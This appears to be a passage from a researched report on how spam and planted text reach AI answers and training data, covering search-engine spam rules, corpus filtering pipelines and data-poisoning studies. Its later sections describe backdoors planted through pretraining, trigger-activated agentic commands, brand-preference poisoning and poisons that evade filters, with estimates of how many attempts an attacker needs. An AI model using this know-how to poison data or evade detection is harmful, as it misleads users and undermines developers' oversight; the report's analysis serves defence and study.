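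OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6 Astra in its system card as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". OpenAI's safety overview repeats the claim and mentions further tests in realistic browsing and professional settings. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't show how often attacks on Astra succeed. VentureBeat singled out Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card for separating prompt injection results by setting, which it said other developers don't do.

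Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real life because its simulated attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This argument is reasonable for an attack on one company but applies less well to a public web page, where, as Anthropic notes, a single injection can compromise any assistant that reads it. If thousands of assistants visit the page, a spammer doesn't need to attack the same user 200 times.

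The tests also cover a different kind of harm from most spam. In the mixed tasks, attackers tried to make the model leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. An assistant that only recommended the limescale powder would not have counted as a failure. The low rates are good evidence about theft and sabotage, but they don't measure how often a page biases an assistant's recommendation.

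### Search engines' rules on manipulating AI answers

Google's search rules apply more directly to biased recommendations. Until May 2026, its definition of spam covered techniques to deceive users or manipulate its search systems into ranking content highly. Webmasto's *Google arama sonuçlarında yapay zeka temizliğine başladı*, a Turkish news report, compares that wording with the new version, which adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

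Google said the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced, according to *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026). The change followed a BBC investigation in which AI tools repeated a reporter's invented claim about eating hot dogs. Experts in a later India TV report saw the change as a sign of tougher enforcement. Both readings could be right. AI summaries are part of Google Search, so the old ban on manipulating search systems arguably covered them already. But site owners can no longer claim the rule is unclear.

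The new wording applies to AI features in Google Search, such as AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary results) and AI Mode (a conversational form of search). It doesn't mention other companies' assistants, so a page that aims only to influence ChatGPT would have to break one of Google's other rules to count as spam. The limescale page breaks at least one, because it contains hidden text. The certification claim may break another, since Google's rule on scams covers attracting users to a site on false pretences, but Google would have to discover that the claim is false to enforce that rule.

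Google's guidance also covers two practices common in GEO. PPC Land explains that the policy on mass-produced content applies to pages generated in bulk with a language model in the hope of appearing in AI summaries. Google's guidance on its AI features also discusses "inauthentic mentions" of products in blogs, videos and forums. The policy leaves a large grey area between these practices and ordinary publicity, such as asking satisfied customers for reviews or sending journalists a press release.

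Google detects violations of its policy through automated systems and, where needed, human review, which can lead to a penalty called a manual action. A site may rank lower or disappear from results. If the owner keeps trying to evade the rules, for example by starting new sites, Google may also exclude the site from features such as Top Stories or remove more of its sections from search. These penalties apply to Google Search, and the policy doesn't mention training Gemini or any other model.

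When a site hosts outside content mainly to exploit its own good ranking, Google may issue a manual action against the relevant pages. This penalty does not apply to search results in the European Economic Area, where Google may instead rank that part of the site separately. A training team that wanted to exclude penalised sites would therefore have to decide which region's penalties to use.

In June 2026, Google began rolling out its second spam update of the year, which enforces its existing policies, including the new wording on AI responses. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reported that Google hadn't said how it would enforce the new wording. It could release a dedicated update, or rely on manual reviews and SpamBrain, its automated spam detector. Enforcement is difficult because a planted recommendation in a forum can read like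 real advice. Site owners can't easily help either, because no dashboard shows them whether an AI answer used their pages.

In August, Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, described signs that a recent Google spam update had focused on mass-generated AI text. In October, Google extended its spam guidelines to a new category of user-generated content, which Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, took as a sign of broader manual actions to come. Neither development shows how many manipulated AI answers Google has prevented.

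Before Google changed its policy, Microsoft told site owners in its Bing webmaster guidelines not to publish content that attempts prompt injection against the language models Bing uses, and warned that it could demote or delist their sites. Microsoft may since have revised that wording. Because the rule names a technique, it is easier to apply to the limescale page's hidden line than Google's rule, which names a result. Google's rule is broader, since it can also cover a campaign of fake reviews that contains no instructions to a model.

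Anthropic has addressed the problem by restricting what people may produce with its models. Southern (2026) reports in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* that the company's updated usage policy in October 2026 named the practice of seeding search and AI-answer sources with misleading content. The same update removed automated publishing from its list of high-risk uses, so Anthropic seems more concerned about deception than about automation. The rule may make Claude less useful to spammers, but it doesn't affect misleading pages that people write by hand or with another company's model, and Claude can still retrieve those.

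### What companies withhold, and the case for secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic did not describe their anti-spam methods when the BBC asked for its investigation, according to India TV's second-hand account. They may still have such methods. Researchers cited in the same account noticed that chatbots now sometimes add warnings or skip questionable sites. But an outsider can't tell whether an assistant skips a site because the search provider ranked it low, the developer blocked it or the model rejected it while reading.

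The main argument for secrecy is that spammers would use the details. If a developer published the signs its filter checks for, or the score at which it rejects a page, the limescale site's owner could edit his page until it passed, without guessing or risking a penalty with each attempt. The Opus 4.5 results give some idea of how much repeated attempts help attackers, whose success rate rose from 4.7% to 63% over a hundred tries. Knowing exactly how a filter works could make much of that trial and error unnecessary.

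A filter that works because few people understand it might also stop working soon after its developer explains it. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Spammers adapt too, and India TV describes them moving to social media, influencer posts and video as search engines get better at filtering their pages.

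Anthropic's Opus 5 card also partly shows how the company decides what to leave out. Anthropic asked another Claude model to review the chapter on Opus 5's own behaviour, and included the request in the card. In it, Anthropic said it didn't want to draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model or disclose competitively sensitive information. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular omission is meant to protect the public from misuse or mainly to protect the company from competitors.

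Secrecy is also only a partial defence. Anyone can publish a page, ask a public assistant about it and check the response, so determined spammers can learn a good deal about a filter without documentation. Honest site owners are less likely to run such experiments, so they may know less about the filters than spammers do.

Companies can also disclose a lot without revealing the details that matter most. Anthropic explains where its two classifiers act and how often attacks get past them, but not how to write an attack that would. It also includes the blocklists it used for two benchmarks, which are presumably lists of sites where the model might have found the answers. Google describes the practices it bans, and when it acts under its policy on hosting outside content, it notifies site owners so that they can appeal. It does not publish how SpamBrain works.

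Developers therefore have strong reasons to keep secret their detection rules, thresholds and lists of suspicious sites they are still watching. They have much less reason to withhold basic facts, such as whether they keep a blocklist for retrieval, how often their filters flag legitimate pages, and whether a spam flag also removes a site from training data. Learning that a search penalty carried over to future models would not help a spammer avoid the penalty, and might give him more reason to fear it. He might move to a new domain sooner, but the search penalty already gives him a reason to do that.

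## How open data pipelines filter spam and block sites

Commercial developers describe their filters in a sentence or two, but some research groups publish their code and data. Anyone can search that data for a particular site and rerun the filters to find out why a page is missing.

Ettinger and colleagues built the Dolma 3 corpus for their Olmo 3 models and published how many web documents each step removed. Dolma 3's design draws on *DataComp-LM* and on FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the company Hugging Face. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains FineWeb's rules and the experiments that led to them.

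| Reason for removal from Dolma 3 | Documents removed | Share of the starting pool |
|---|---|---|
| Address on a blocklist | 2.3 billion | 0.9% |
| Too short or too long | 103.4 billion | 40.4% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 56.5 billion | 22.1% |
| Heavy repetition within the document | 32.1 billion | 12.5% |
| Too little left after cutting boilerplate lines | 7.1 billion | 2.8% |
| Not in English | 6.2 billion | 2.4% |
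| Too many suspect sentences | 9.3 billion | 3.7% |
| Exact copy | about 26 billion | about 10% |
| Near-copy | about 3 billion | about 1% |
| Low quality score, or topic already well covered | about 6.5 billion | about 3% |

These counts are approximate. The first seven add up to slightly more than the total reduction the team reports for those steps, and the last three come from subtracting one running total from the next. Each page also counts only against the first rule it fails, so applying the rules in a different order would give different shares. Even so, the blocklist clearly accounts for very little of the filtering, since the length rule alone removed 45 times as many documents.

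### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl selects pages before any of these steps. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla study that draws on interviews with the nonprofit's staff, describes an almost entirely automated process that favours pages on frequently linked domains. The crawl covers only a small part of the web and doesn't copy whole sites.

Common Crawl deliberately removes very little of what it collects, because its users need different things. A researcher studying hate speech, for example, needs pages that a model developer would throw away. Common Crawl wrote in an undated post that spam shouldn't matter for language research as long as it makes up a very low percentage of documents. That is reasonable for someone studying how people use English, but less reassuring for a question about an obscure descaling powder, where a few spam pages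 may be most of what the web has on the subject.

Common Crawl's closest thing to a spam filter is its ranking of sites by links. A post by its engineer Sebastian Nagel (Common Crawl, 2017) presented its first map of links between hosts, which covered 385 million hosts and 2.5 billion links. Common Crawl produced a ranked list for expanding the crawl using harmonic centrality, a measure it described as having "less influence from spam". It has since marked the post as obsolete, but still publishes harmonic centrality every month alongside PageRank, the link-based score that Google's founders developed.

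PageRank depends on how many sites link to a site and on those sites' own PageRank scores. Harmonic centrality, in its usual form, uses distance instead, giving a site 1 point for each site that links to it directly, half a point for each site two links away, a third of a point for each site three links away, and so on. If the limescale site's owner sets up 1,000 empty sites that all link to his shop, they add 1,000 points. One link from a newspaper that 100,000 other sites link to would add about 50,000.

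Harmonic centrality gives low scores to a cluster of fake sites that no other sites link to. It offers much less protection against spam that a popular site links to, or spam hosted on a popular site, such as a planted comment or a hacked page.

*Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls* tested link-based rankings on two academic crawls, of 6.3 billion and 1 billion pages. Methods that count the domains within a few links of a site avoided spam far better than PageRank-style methods did. Harmonic centrality also relies on link distances, so this result supports Common Crawl's choice of it, but only indirectly. A low rank doesn't necessarily keep a site out of a crawl, since the crawler design discussed in the study still visits low-ranked domains at a small default rate.

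Links are also a poor guide to which pages are worth training on. *DataComp-LM* reports that a model trained on only the top 20% of pages by PageRank scored 26.1 on the paper's main benchmark measure, compared with 27.5 without PageRank filtering.

As Baack notes, Common Crawl found pages differently before 2017. From 2013 to 2016, it worked from addresses donated by Blekko, a small search engine. Dolma 3 includes snapshots from those years, so a search company's choice of pages influenced part of a recent training corpus. But Blekko supplied starting points for the crawl, not a list of spam sites to avoid.

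### Blocklists

Only the blocklist step in Dolma 3 removes pages because of the site they come from. Ettinger and colleagues dropped every document whose address contained banned words or parts of words. They took these from the lists used for FineWeb and for RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus for the Falcon models.

The list described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) has about 4.6 million entries, of which about 4.5 million are adult sites. Phishing and malware come next with 42,445, followed by much smaller categories such as dating (3,829) and gambling (1,365). These categories would not cover the limescale site, or most of the sites that a search engine penalises for hidden text or mass-produced pages. Ettinger and colleagues describe their own list as an expanded one that targets spam as well as adult content, so it may go further, but it removed only 0.9% of documents.

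Universities originally used the RefinedWeb list to block sites on their networks. It appears to be a version of the UT1 blocklist, which schools also use and which *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes. People contribute some UT1 entries, and programs find others by going through known indexes and search engines and by exploring addresses already on the list. Fabrice Prigent, who maintains it, updates it two or three times a week. The list is practical for corpus builders because it's free and large, but its contributors were deciding what students should be able to open, not what a model should learn from.

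The age of the pipeline's copy of the list matters more than how often the original changes. A pipeline that uses a copy from 2023 will miss a spam domain registered in 2024, unless the new address contains a banned word. Blocking an address can also remove legitimate pages. Dolma 3 draws on snapshots going back to 2013, and a match on an address removes the page from all of them. If a spammer buys a respectable site's expired domain and the list later includes it, the pipeline discards the site's earlier pages along with the spam.

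The Falcon team checked the blocklist for false positives by running it over 832 million pages, of which it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. The team then inspected every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages and removed the wrongly listed domains, which included pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms. There were fewer than 100 of these domains, but they accounted for a significant portion of the pages the list blocked. A site with 300 pages would not have reached the threshold for inspection, so if it was listed by mistake, it probably stayed on the list.

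### Length, symbols, repetition and language

Most of the rules applied after the blocklist are not specific to spam. They measure features such as a page's length, the proportion of its characters that are letters, and how often its lines repeat. They catch a page of 40 product names and a price, but also login screens and picture galleries.

Penedo and colleagues developed some of FineWeb's rules by experiment. They collected over 50 statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text, and looked for values that were much more common in the worse one. This gave them 16 possible rules. They trained small models on text filtered by each rule and kept the three that helped most:

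- A document goes if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation. This removed about 10% of tokens.
- It goes if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, which removed about 12%.
- It goes if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, which removed about 4%.

Together these rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Penedo and colleagues rejected a stricter rule from C4, an earlier corpus, that deletes every line without closing punctuation. It improved results more than any other single C4 rule but removed about 30% of the tokens. Corpus builders often have to choose between stricter filtering and more training text.

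Some of Dolma 3's rules come closer to targeting spam. One deletes lines that contain shop boilerplate such as "items in cart", and drops the document if almost nothing is left. Another drops documents in which at least 20% of sentences are suspect, for instance because they have many capitalised words. Academic PDFs go through a separate process with an explicit spam rule. Ettinger and colleagues removed an English PDF if words associated with spam or search engine optimization made up more than 0.4% of its text. An honest study of search engine optimization could easily exceed that limit, which is 20 such words in a 5,000-word paper.

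Language identification uses a small classifier that estimates the probability that a document is in English. Both FineWeb and Dolma 3 require a probability of at least 0.65. Many pages in other languages had probably failed earlier rules, so the 2.4% in the table may understate their share of the pool. When Graf and colleagues ran Dolma 3's public filters on pages with comments, they grouped the language classifier with a rule that requires common English words. That stage removed about 60% of the pages that reached it.

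Cost is one reason the rules are so crude. Filtering all 252.6 billion documents took about $11,300 in computing. If a more careful check, such as comparing a page's claims with other sources, cost one cent per page, applying it to just the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication would cost $97 million, about 35 times what the team estimates it cost to train its main model.

### Near-duplicate removal

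Spammers often publish the same text on many domains, and deduplication is good at finding identical copies. The software computes a hash (a short code derived from the text) for every document and keeps one document per hash. In Dolma 3, this removed 67% of the documents that had passed the earlier rules.

A copy with a different footer has a different hash, so the pipeline must also measure partial overlap. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words or tokens. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. For example, a 900-word advert has 896 five-word runs. If it appears on a second site with the product's name changed in ten separate places, each change affects five runs. The two versions then share 846 of 946 distinct runs, so s is about 0.89.

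Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion documents would take about 80 billion billion comparisons. MinHash avoids this. A hash function assigns every run a number, effectively at random, and the software records only the lowest number in each document. The lowest number in the two documents combined is equally likely to come from any of their distinct runs, and both documents have it only if it comes from a run they share. The two documents therefore have the same lowest number with probability s, the fraction of their distinct runs that appear in both. The software repeats this with many hash functions, giving each document a list of numbers.

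It then divides the list into b bands of r numbers each, and treats two documents as a match if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on a whole band with probability s^r, so they fail to match on that band with probability 1 − s^r. They fail on all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of a match is therefore:

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Dolma 3 uses 26 bands of 11 hashes, and two documents match if all the hashes in any band agree. For documents with a similarity of 0.8, a given band matches with probability 0.8^11, or about 0.086, and fails with probability 0.914. All 26 bands fail with probability 0.914^26, or about 0.097, which leaves about a 90% chance of a match. FineWeb uses 14 bands of 8, which makes it more likely to match documents that are only moderately similar.

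| Similarity | Chance of a match in Dolma 3 | Chance of a match in FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 99.99% | 99.96% |

FineWeb removes matches directly, while Dolma 3 checks them again with a stricter comparison. In either pipeline, the advert with the changed product name would match the original more than 99.9% of the time. Fifty separately written articles praising the same powder would share the product's name but few runs of five words, so their similarity would probably be well below 0.3 and almost none would match. Deduplication therefore catches copied spam but not spam that a person or language model has written afresh for each site.

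Dolma 3's deduplication also misses some near-copies because Ettinger and colleagues split the corpus into 32 parts and looked for near-copies only within each part. If they assigned documents at random, 50 near-copies of one advert would be spread over about 25 parts, and one would survive in each. Exact copies don't survive this way because the team compared hashes across the whole corpus.

From each group of near-copies, FineWeb keeps a random member and Dolma 3 keeps the one with the latest crawl date. Neither pipeline tries to work out who wrote the text first, so if a spam site copies a legitimate article and surrounds it with adverts, the spam site's copy may stay in the corpus instead of the original.

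Removing more duplicates can make training data worse. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 of their snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. In one snapshot from 2013, this left only about 10% of the text. They trained one model on that remaining text and another on the text they had removed, after deduplicating it separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The researchers found more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords in the text they had kept. A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years and get copied, while a lot of junk appears once and vanishes. FineWeb's final version removes near-copies only within each snapshot. Ettinger and colleagues still deduplicated across the whole corpus, but then repeated the documents that their quality classifier rated highly.

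### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier learns from two sets of documents, one of good examples and one of ordinary web pages. The kind used in *DataComp-LM* and Dolma 3 learns which words and short word sequences are more common in the good examples, then scores each new document by how closely it resembles them.

The choice of good examples makes a large difference. *DataComp-LM* trained classifiers on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples, and kept the top-scoring 10% of web pages. The resulting language model scored 35.7 on the main benchmark measure when the good examples came from Wikipedia. It scored 41.0 when they combined synthetic instructions and answers with popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Keeping the top 15% of pages instead lowered that score to 39.8, and keeping the top 20% lowered it to 38.7.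 "Quality" in this field mostly means whatever improves a model's test results, and *DataComp-LM* found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for picking out good training data.

For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues added two collections of chatbot conversations to the good pile. Their ordinary pile was 30 gigabytes of web text that had already passed basic filtering. Neither pile is labelled for spam or honesty. The classifier learns to separate clear, helpful-sounding explanations from everything else, so its training doesn't teach it to mark down a clear explanation with a false claim, such as the limescale article.

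Spam written by a language model may also pass quality filters, since many of the filters' examples of good text come from language models. *DataComp-LM* left out all web pages from 2023 onwards, partly to keep large amounts of machine-written text out of its pool. Dolma 3 includes pages up to the end of 2024.

FineWeb-Edu is a smaller version of FineWeb, filtered for educational value. Penedo and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value. They then trained a classifier that needs less computing power to imitate those ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on the result scored 57% on a set of school science questions, up from 46% with ordinary FineWeb. The classifier's F1 score, which combines how many of its picks were right with how many of the good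 pages it found, was 82%. This score measures agreement with Llama's ratings, and nobody checked whether the pages were true.

Such tests show that these filters remove a lot of text that is useless for training. The tests are poor at detecting a single planted claim. No standard benchmark has a question about an obscure descaling powder, so a filter could let through every false product claim on the web and still score higher than the alternatives.

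For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted documents into 24 topics, then ranked each document only against others on its topic. This stops science pages from crowding out everything else, but in a topic full of spam, a page can rank well just by looking better than the other pages on that topic. However, the team also limited how much each topic contributes to the final mix.

### Commercial pipelines

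Commercial pipelines probably use similar techniques. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl, usually one published by someone else. Penedo and colleagues describe related methods at several companies. OpenAI filtered the Common Crawl text for GPT-3 with a quality classifier and removed near-copies with MinHash. For Llama 3, Meta used a classifier trained on AI ratings.

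The details are harder to infer because, as Penedo and colleagues observe, companies often treat their methods for selecting training data as trade secrets. A company with its own crawler may also choose pages quite differently from Common Crawl, and it can afford more expensive checks than a research group. Baack criticises the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl as simplistic because they concentrate on pornography and boilerplate and leave other problems untouched. The criticism fits the inherited blocklists in Dolma 3, but it may not apply to a large company's current filters.

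Open pipelines provide the least evidence about whether developers reuse search engines' spam flags. None of Dolma 3's published steps uses them, but the Allen Institute, unlike Google, doesn't run a web search engine and has no spam flags of its own to reuse.

According to Penedo and colleagues, Google's sister company DeepMind filtered the web text used to train Gopher, an older model, with SafeSearch, which hides explicit results from people who search with Google. A filter built for search therefore helped determine what a language model learned from. SafeSearch looks for explicit content, not spam, and Gopher dates from 2021, so this precedent doesn't establish what Google does with Gemini, but it makes it more plausible that Google would use its spam scores to filter training data.

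## Experiments with poisoned training data

No step in an open pipeline checks for planted text, so some will probably reach the training corpus. The harm depends on how much planted text it takes to change a model's behaviour. Researchers test this by planting text in a corpus, training a model on that corpus and comparing it with a model trained only on clean text.

Many of these experiments involve a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The owner of the limescale site has the simpler aim of making a model favour his powder whenever anyone asks about limescale, with no trigger. Backdoor experiments are therefore only partly relevant to spam, but they include the best-known result in this field.

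### How little poison is enough

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of gibberish. These documents were meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

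The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and by the end of training the increases exceeded 200.

Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which came to about 260 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The 250 poisoned documents supplied 420,000 of these tokens, or 0.00016%. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus, but the extra clean text in the larger corpus did not weaken the backdoor.

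Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted several backdoors by controlling 0.1% of the training data. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, roughly 600 times as many as Souly's team needed. If the assumption were correct, larger models would be safer, because they are trained on larger corpora and an attacker would have to plant more text.

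Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that outsiders could get text into large datasets. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can change what later users download. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could use this method to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of images and captions, for about $60. The method works less well against Common Crawl, which distributes stored copies of pages, because a domain's new owner can change only future snapshots.

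According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of an early version of the Dolma corpus. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of documents in the newer Dolma 3, but this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.27% because it counts documents rather than tokens.

The number of poisoned examples has also mattered more than their share of the training data in some other settings. Souly and colleagues got the same result with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They also fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

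The figure of 250 does not hold for every attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a small model secretly call a software tool. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at around 1,000. More complicated behaviour may need more examples, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

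Poison can also make a model worse in general, and here share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage approximately follows

Δ ≈ Cε^a

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text and ε is the share of poisoned tokens. C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Spreading the same amount of poison through a larger corpus lowers ε and therefore the damage. A developer can count on a huge corpus to dilute ordinary junk, but apparently not to dilute a backdoor.

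Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the corpus, so they did not test whether 250 documents full of gibberish would get past the filters. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues had found that a gibberish backdoor did survive, but they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters. In Souly and colleagues' English-to-German test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

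A backdoor that survives later training would be hard for a developer to notice without knowing the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned training data to make models write a particular computer command when a trigger appeared, then put the models through three further stages of training. After those stages, the models never wrote the command on the study's main test without a trigger, and they kept their normal abilities.

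### From a comment section to the corpus

The limescale site's owner could also promote his powder in comments on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues, whose test of planted comments appeared in the first section, developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how often such text would reach a corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

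- A page is injectable if outsiders can post on it. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl.
- The planted text is captured if it survives text extraction, which it did in 71.9% of cases.
- A page is not filtered if it passes the filters for Dolma 3. The general rules, which include the blocklist, let through 28.8% of pages. The English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, or 5.5% overall.

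The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated commenting.

That number assumes the attacker picks pages at random, and more than 96% of pages have no comments. On pages that do have comments, the chance of inclusion is about 4%, so 250 inclusions would take about 6,300 successful posts.

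But the estimate understates how hard it is to post. Graf and colleagues separately found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, they would need about 820,000 random attempts instead of 190,000. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators or comment-spam filters that remove posts before a crawler visits.

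The target of 250 may be wrong for comments too. The documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments would contain about 9,400 words in total. The experiment, which succeeded with 250 much longer documents, doesn't show that 250 comments would be enough for a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This comparison overstates the threat. To reach that share, an attacker would have to post on every page in the crawl that has comments, and each comment would be a small part of its page, whereas a Wikipedia article counts in full.

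The researchers had a language model revise the wording of the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the extraction and filtering steps, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly.

Advertisements also let outsiders place text on many sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertising network fills them only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it.

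The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most advertisements now appeared, but usually in a separate frame whose text does not become part of the page. None of the text found in the remaining ad slots came from an advertiser. The limescale site's owner therefore couldn't get text into the corpus by buying this kind of advertising. The study left out sponsored articles, which are part of the page and would probably be extracted like any other article.

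### What planted preferences did to models

Text in a training corpus doesn't necessarily change the model. To test whether it does, Graf and colleagues trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on corpora that included short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Such a preference is much closer to what a marketer wants than a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. The researchers compared pairs of answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and recorded how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer with the planted preference.

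The table shows how many percentage points the score rose compared with a clean model of the same size. The columns give the share of training tokens that came from planted text.

| Model size | 0.001%, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after fine-tuning | 0.1%, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
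| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the largest model chose the planted preference 71.5% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 52.5% for an equivalent model trained on clean data. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples reduced the difference from 19.0 points to 2.6 points.

The remaining effect is probably real but small, because the score rose at every model size and every rate tested with this format. Much of the variation may be noise, though, since a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference to the largest model after fine-tuning. The effect might be too small for a user to notice.

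The poison in the table imitated a chat transcript, and a filter could easily find its user and assistant labels. Poison without any labels, which looked most like ordinary writing, worked almost as well before fine-tuning, moving the largest model by 18.2 points. The effect did not survive fine-tuning, after which that model scored 0.3 points below its clean counterpart.

The results also give some indication that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the corpus when instilling a preference. The models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poisoning 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's corpus, or about 284,000 tokens, raised its score by 11.1 points. Poisoning 0.01% of the smallest model's corpus, or 260,000 tokens, raised its score by 9.5 points. The effects were therefore similar even though the shares differed tenfold. This is a rough comparison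 of two runs, but it agrees with the backdoor results.

If the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens, a spammer would need about 5,700 comments of 50 tokens each to reach 284,000. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, getting that many into a corpus would take over four million random attempts, compared with 190,000 for the backdoor. Fine-tuning would then remove most of the effect, so a spammer with one product to sell would be doing a lot of work for an uncertain return.

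### Which poison the filters catch

Some poisoned text is easy to find. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. They taught models a secret response to a secret prompt by adding poisoned texts that made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text, so searching the corpus for them would have found nothing. But an optimization program had chosen the poisoned texts' words for their effect on the model's parameters, which left the texts visibly garbled, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The paper does not report how many legitimate texts the classifier would also reject.

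Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested poisoned examples that looked like ordinary questions and answers. An attacker contributes these examples to make a model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tried to detect the poisoned ones with three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge.

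The best detector found 38.8% of the poisoned examples (recall), and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.378. The language model judge had an F1 score of 0.024.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned data that is even harder to recognise. They instructed one model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to thousands of unrelated requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The remaining answers looked harmless, but the fine-tuned models still picked up the preference for the target.

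The researchers tested 11 defences that work on the training data, and none reliably stopped the attack. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers about its favourites when they had removed only a random tenth of the data. The figure was 64% after a judge with a full description of the attack had filtered the data, and 60% after another model had paraphrased every answer in the data. Even a classifier trained on samples of the poison stopped the attack for only one of four targets.

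Graf and colleagues tested a different approach, in which a language model rephrases noisy web text before training. Some developers do this, and it can remove poison by accident. The table compares the results, from crude to natural-looking poison.

| What the planted text looks like | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | Quality classifier (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Flagged all of it |
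| Examples with an odd marker word | Word counts, and separately a language model judge (Draganov and colleagues) | Each flagged all of it |
| Random characters after a trigger | Rewriting (Graf and colleagues) | Survived in 1.2% of documents |
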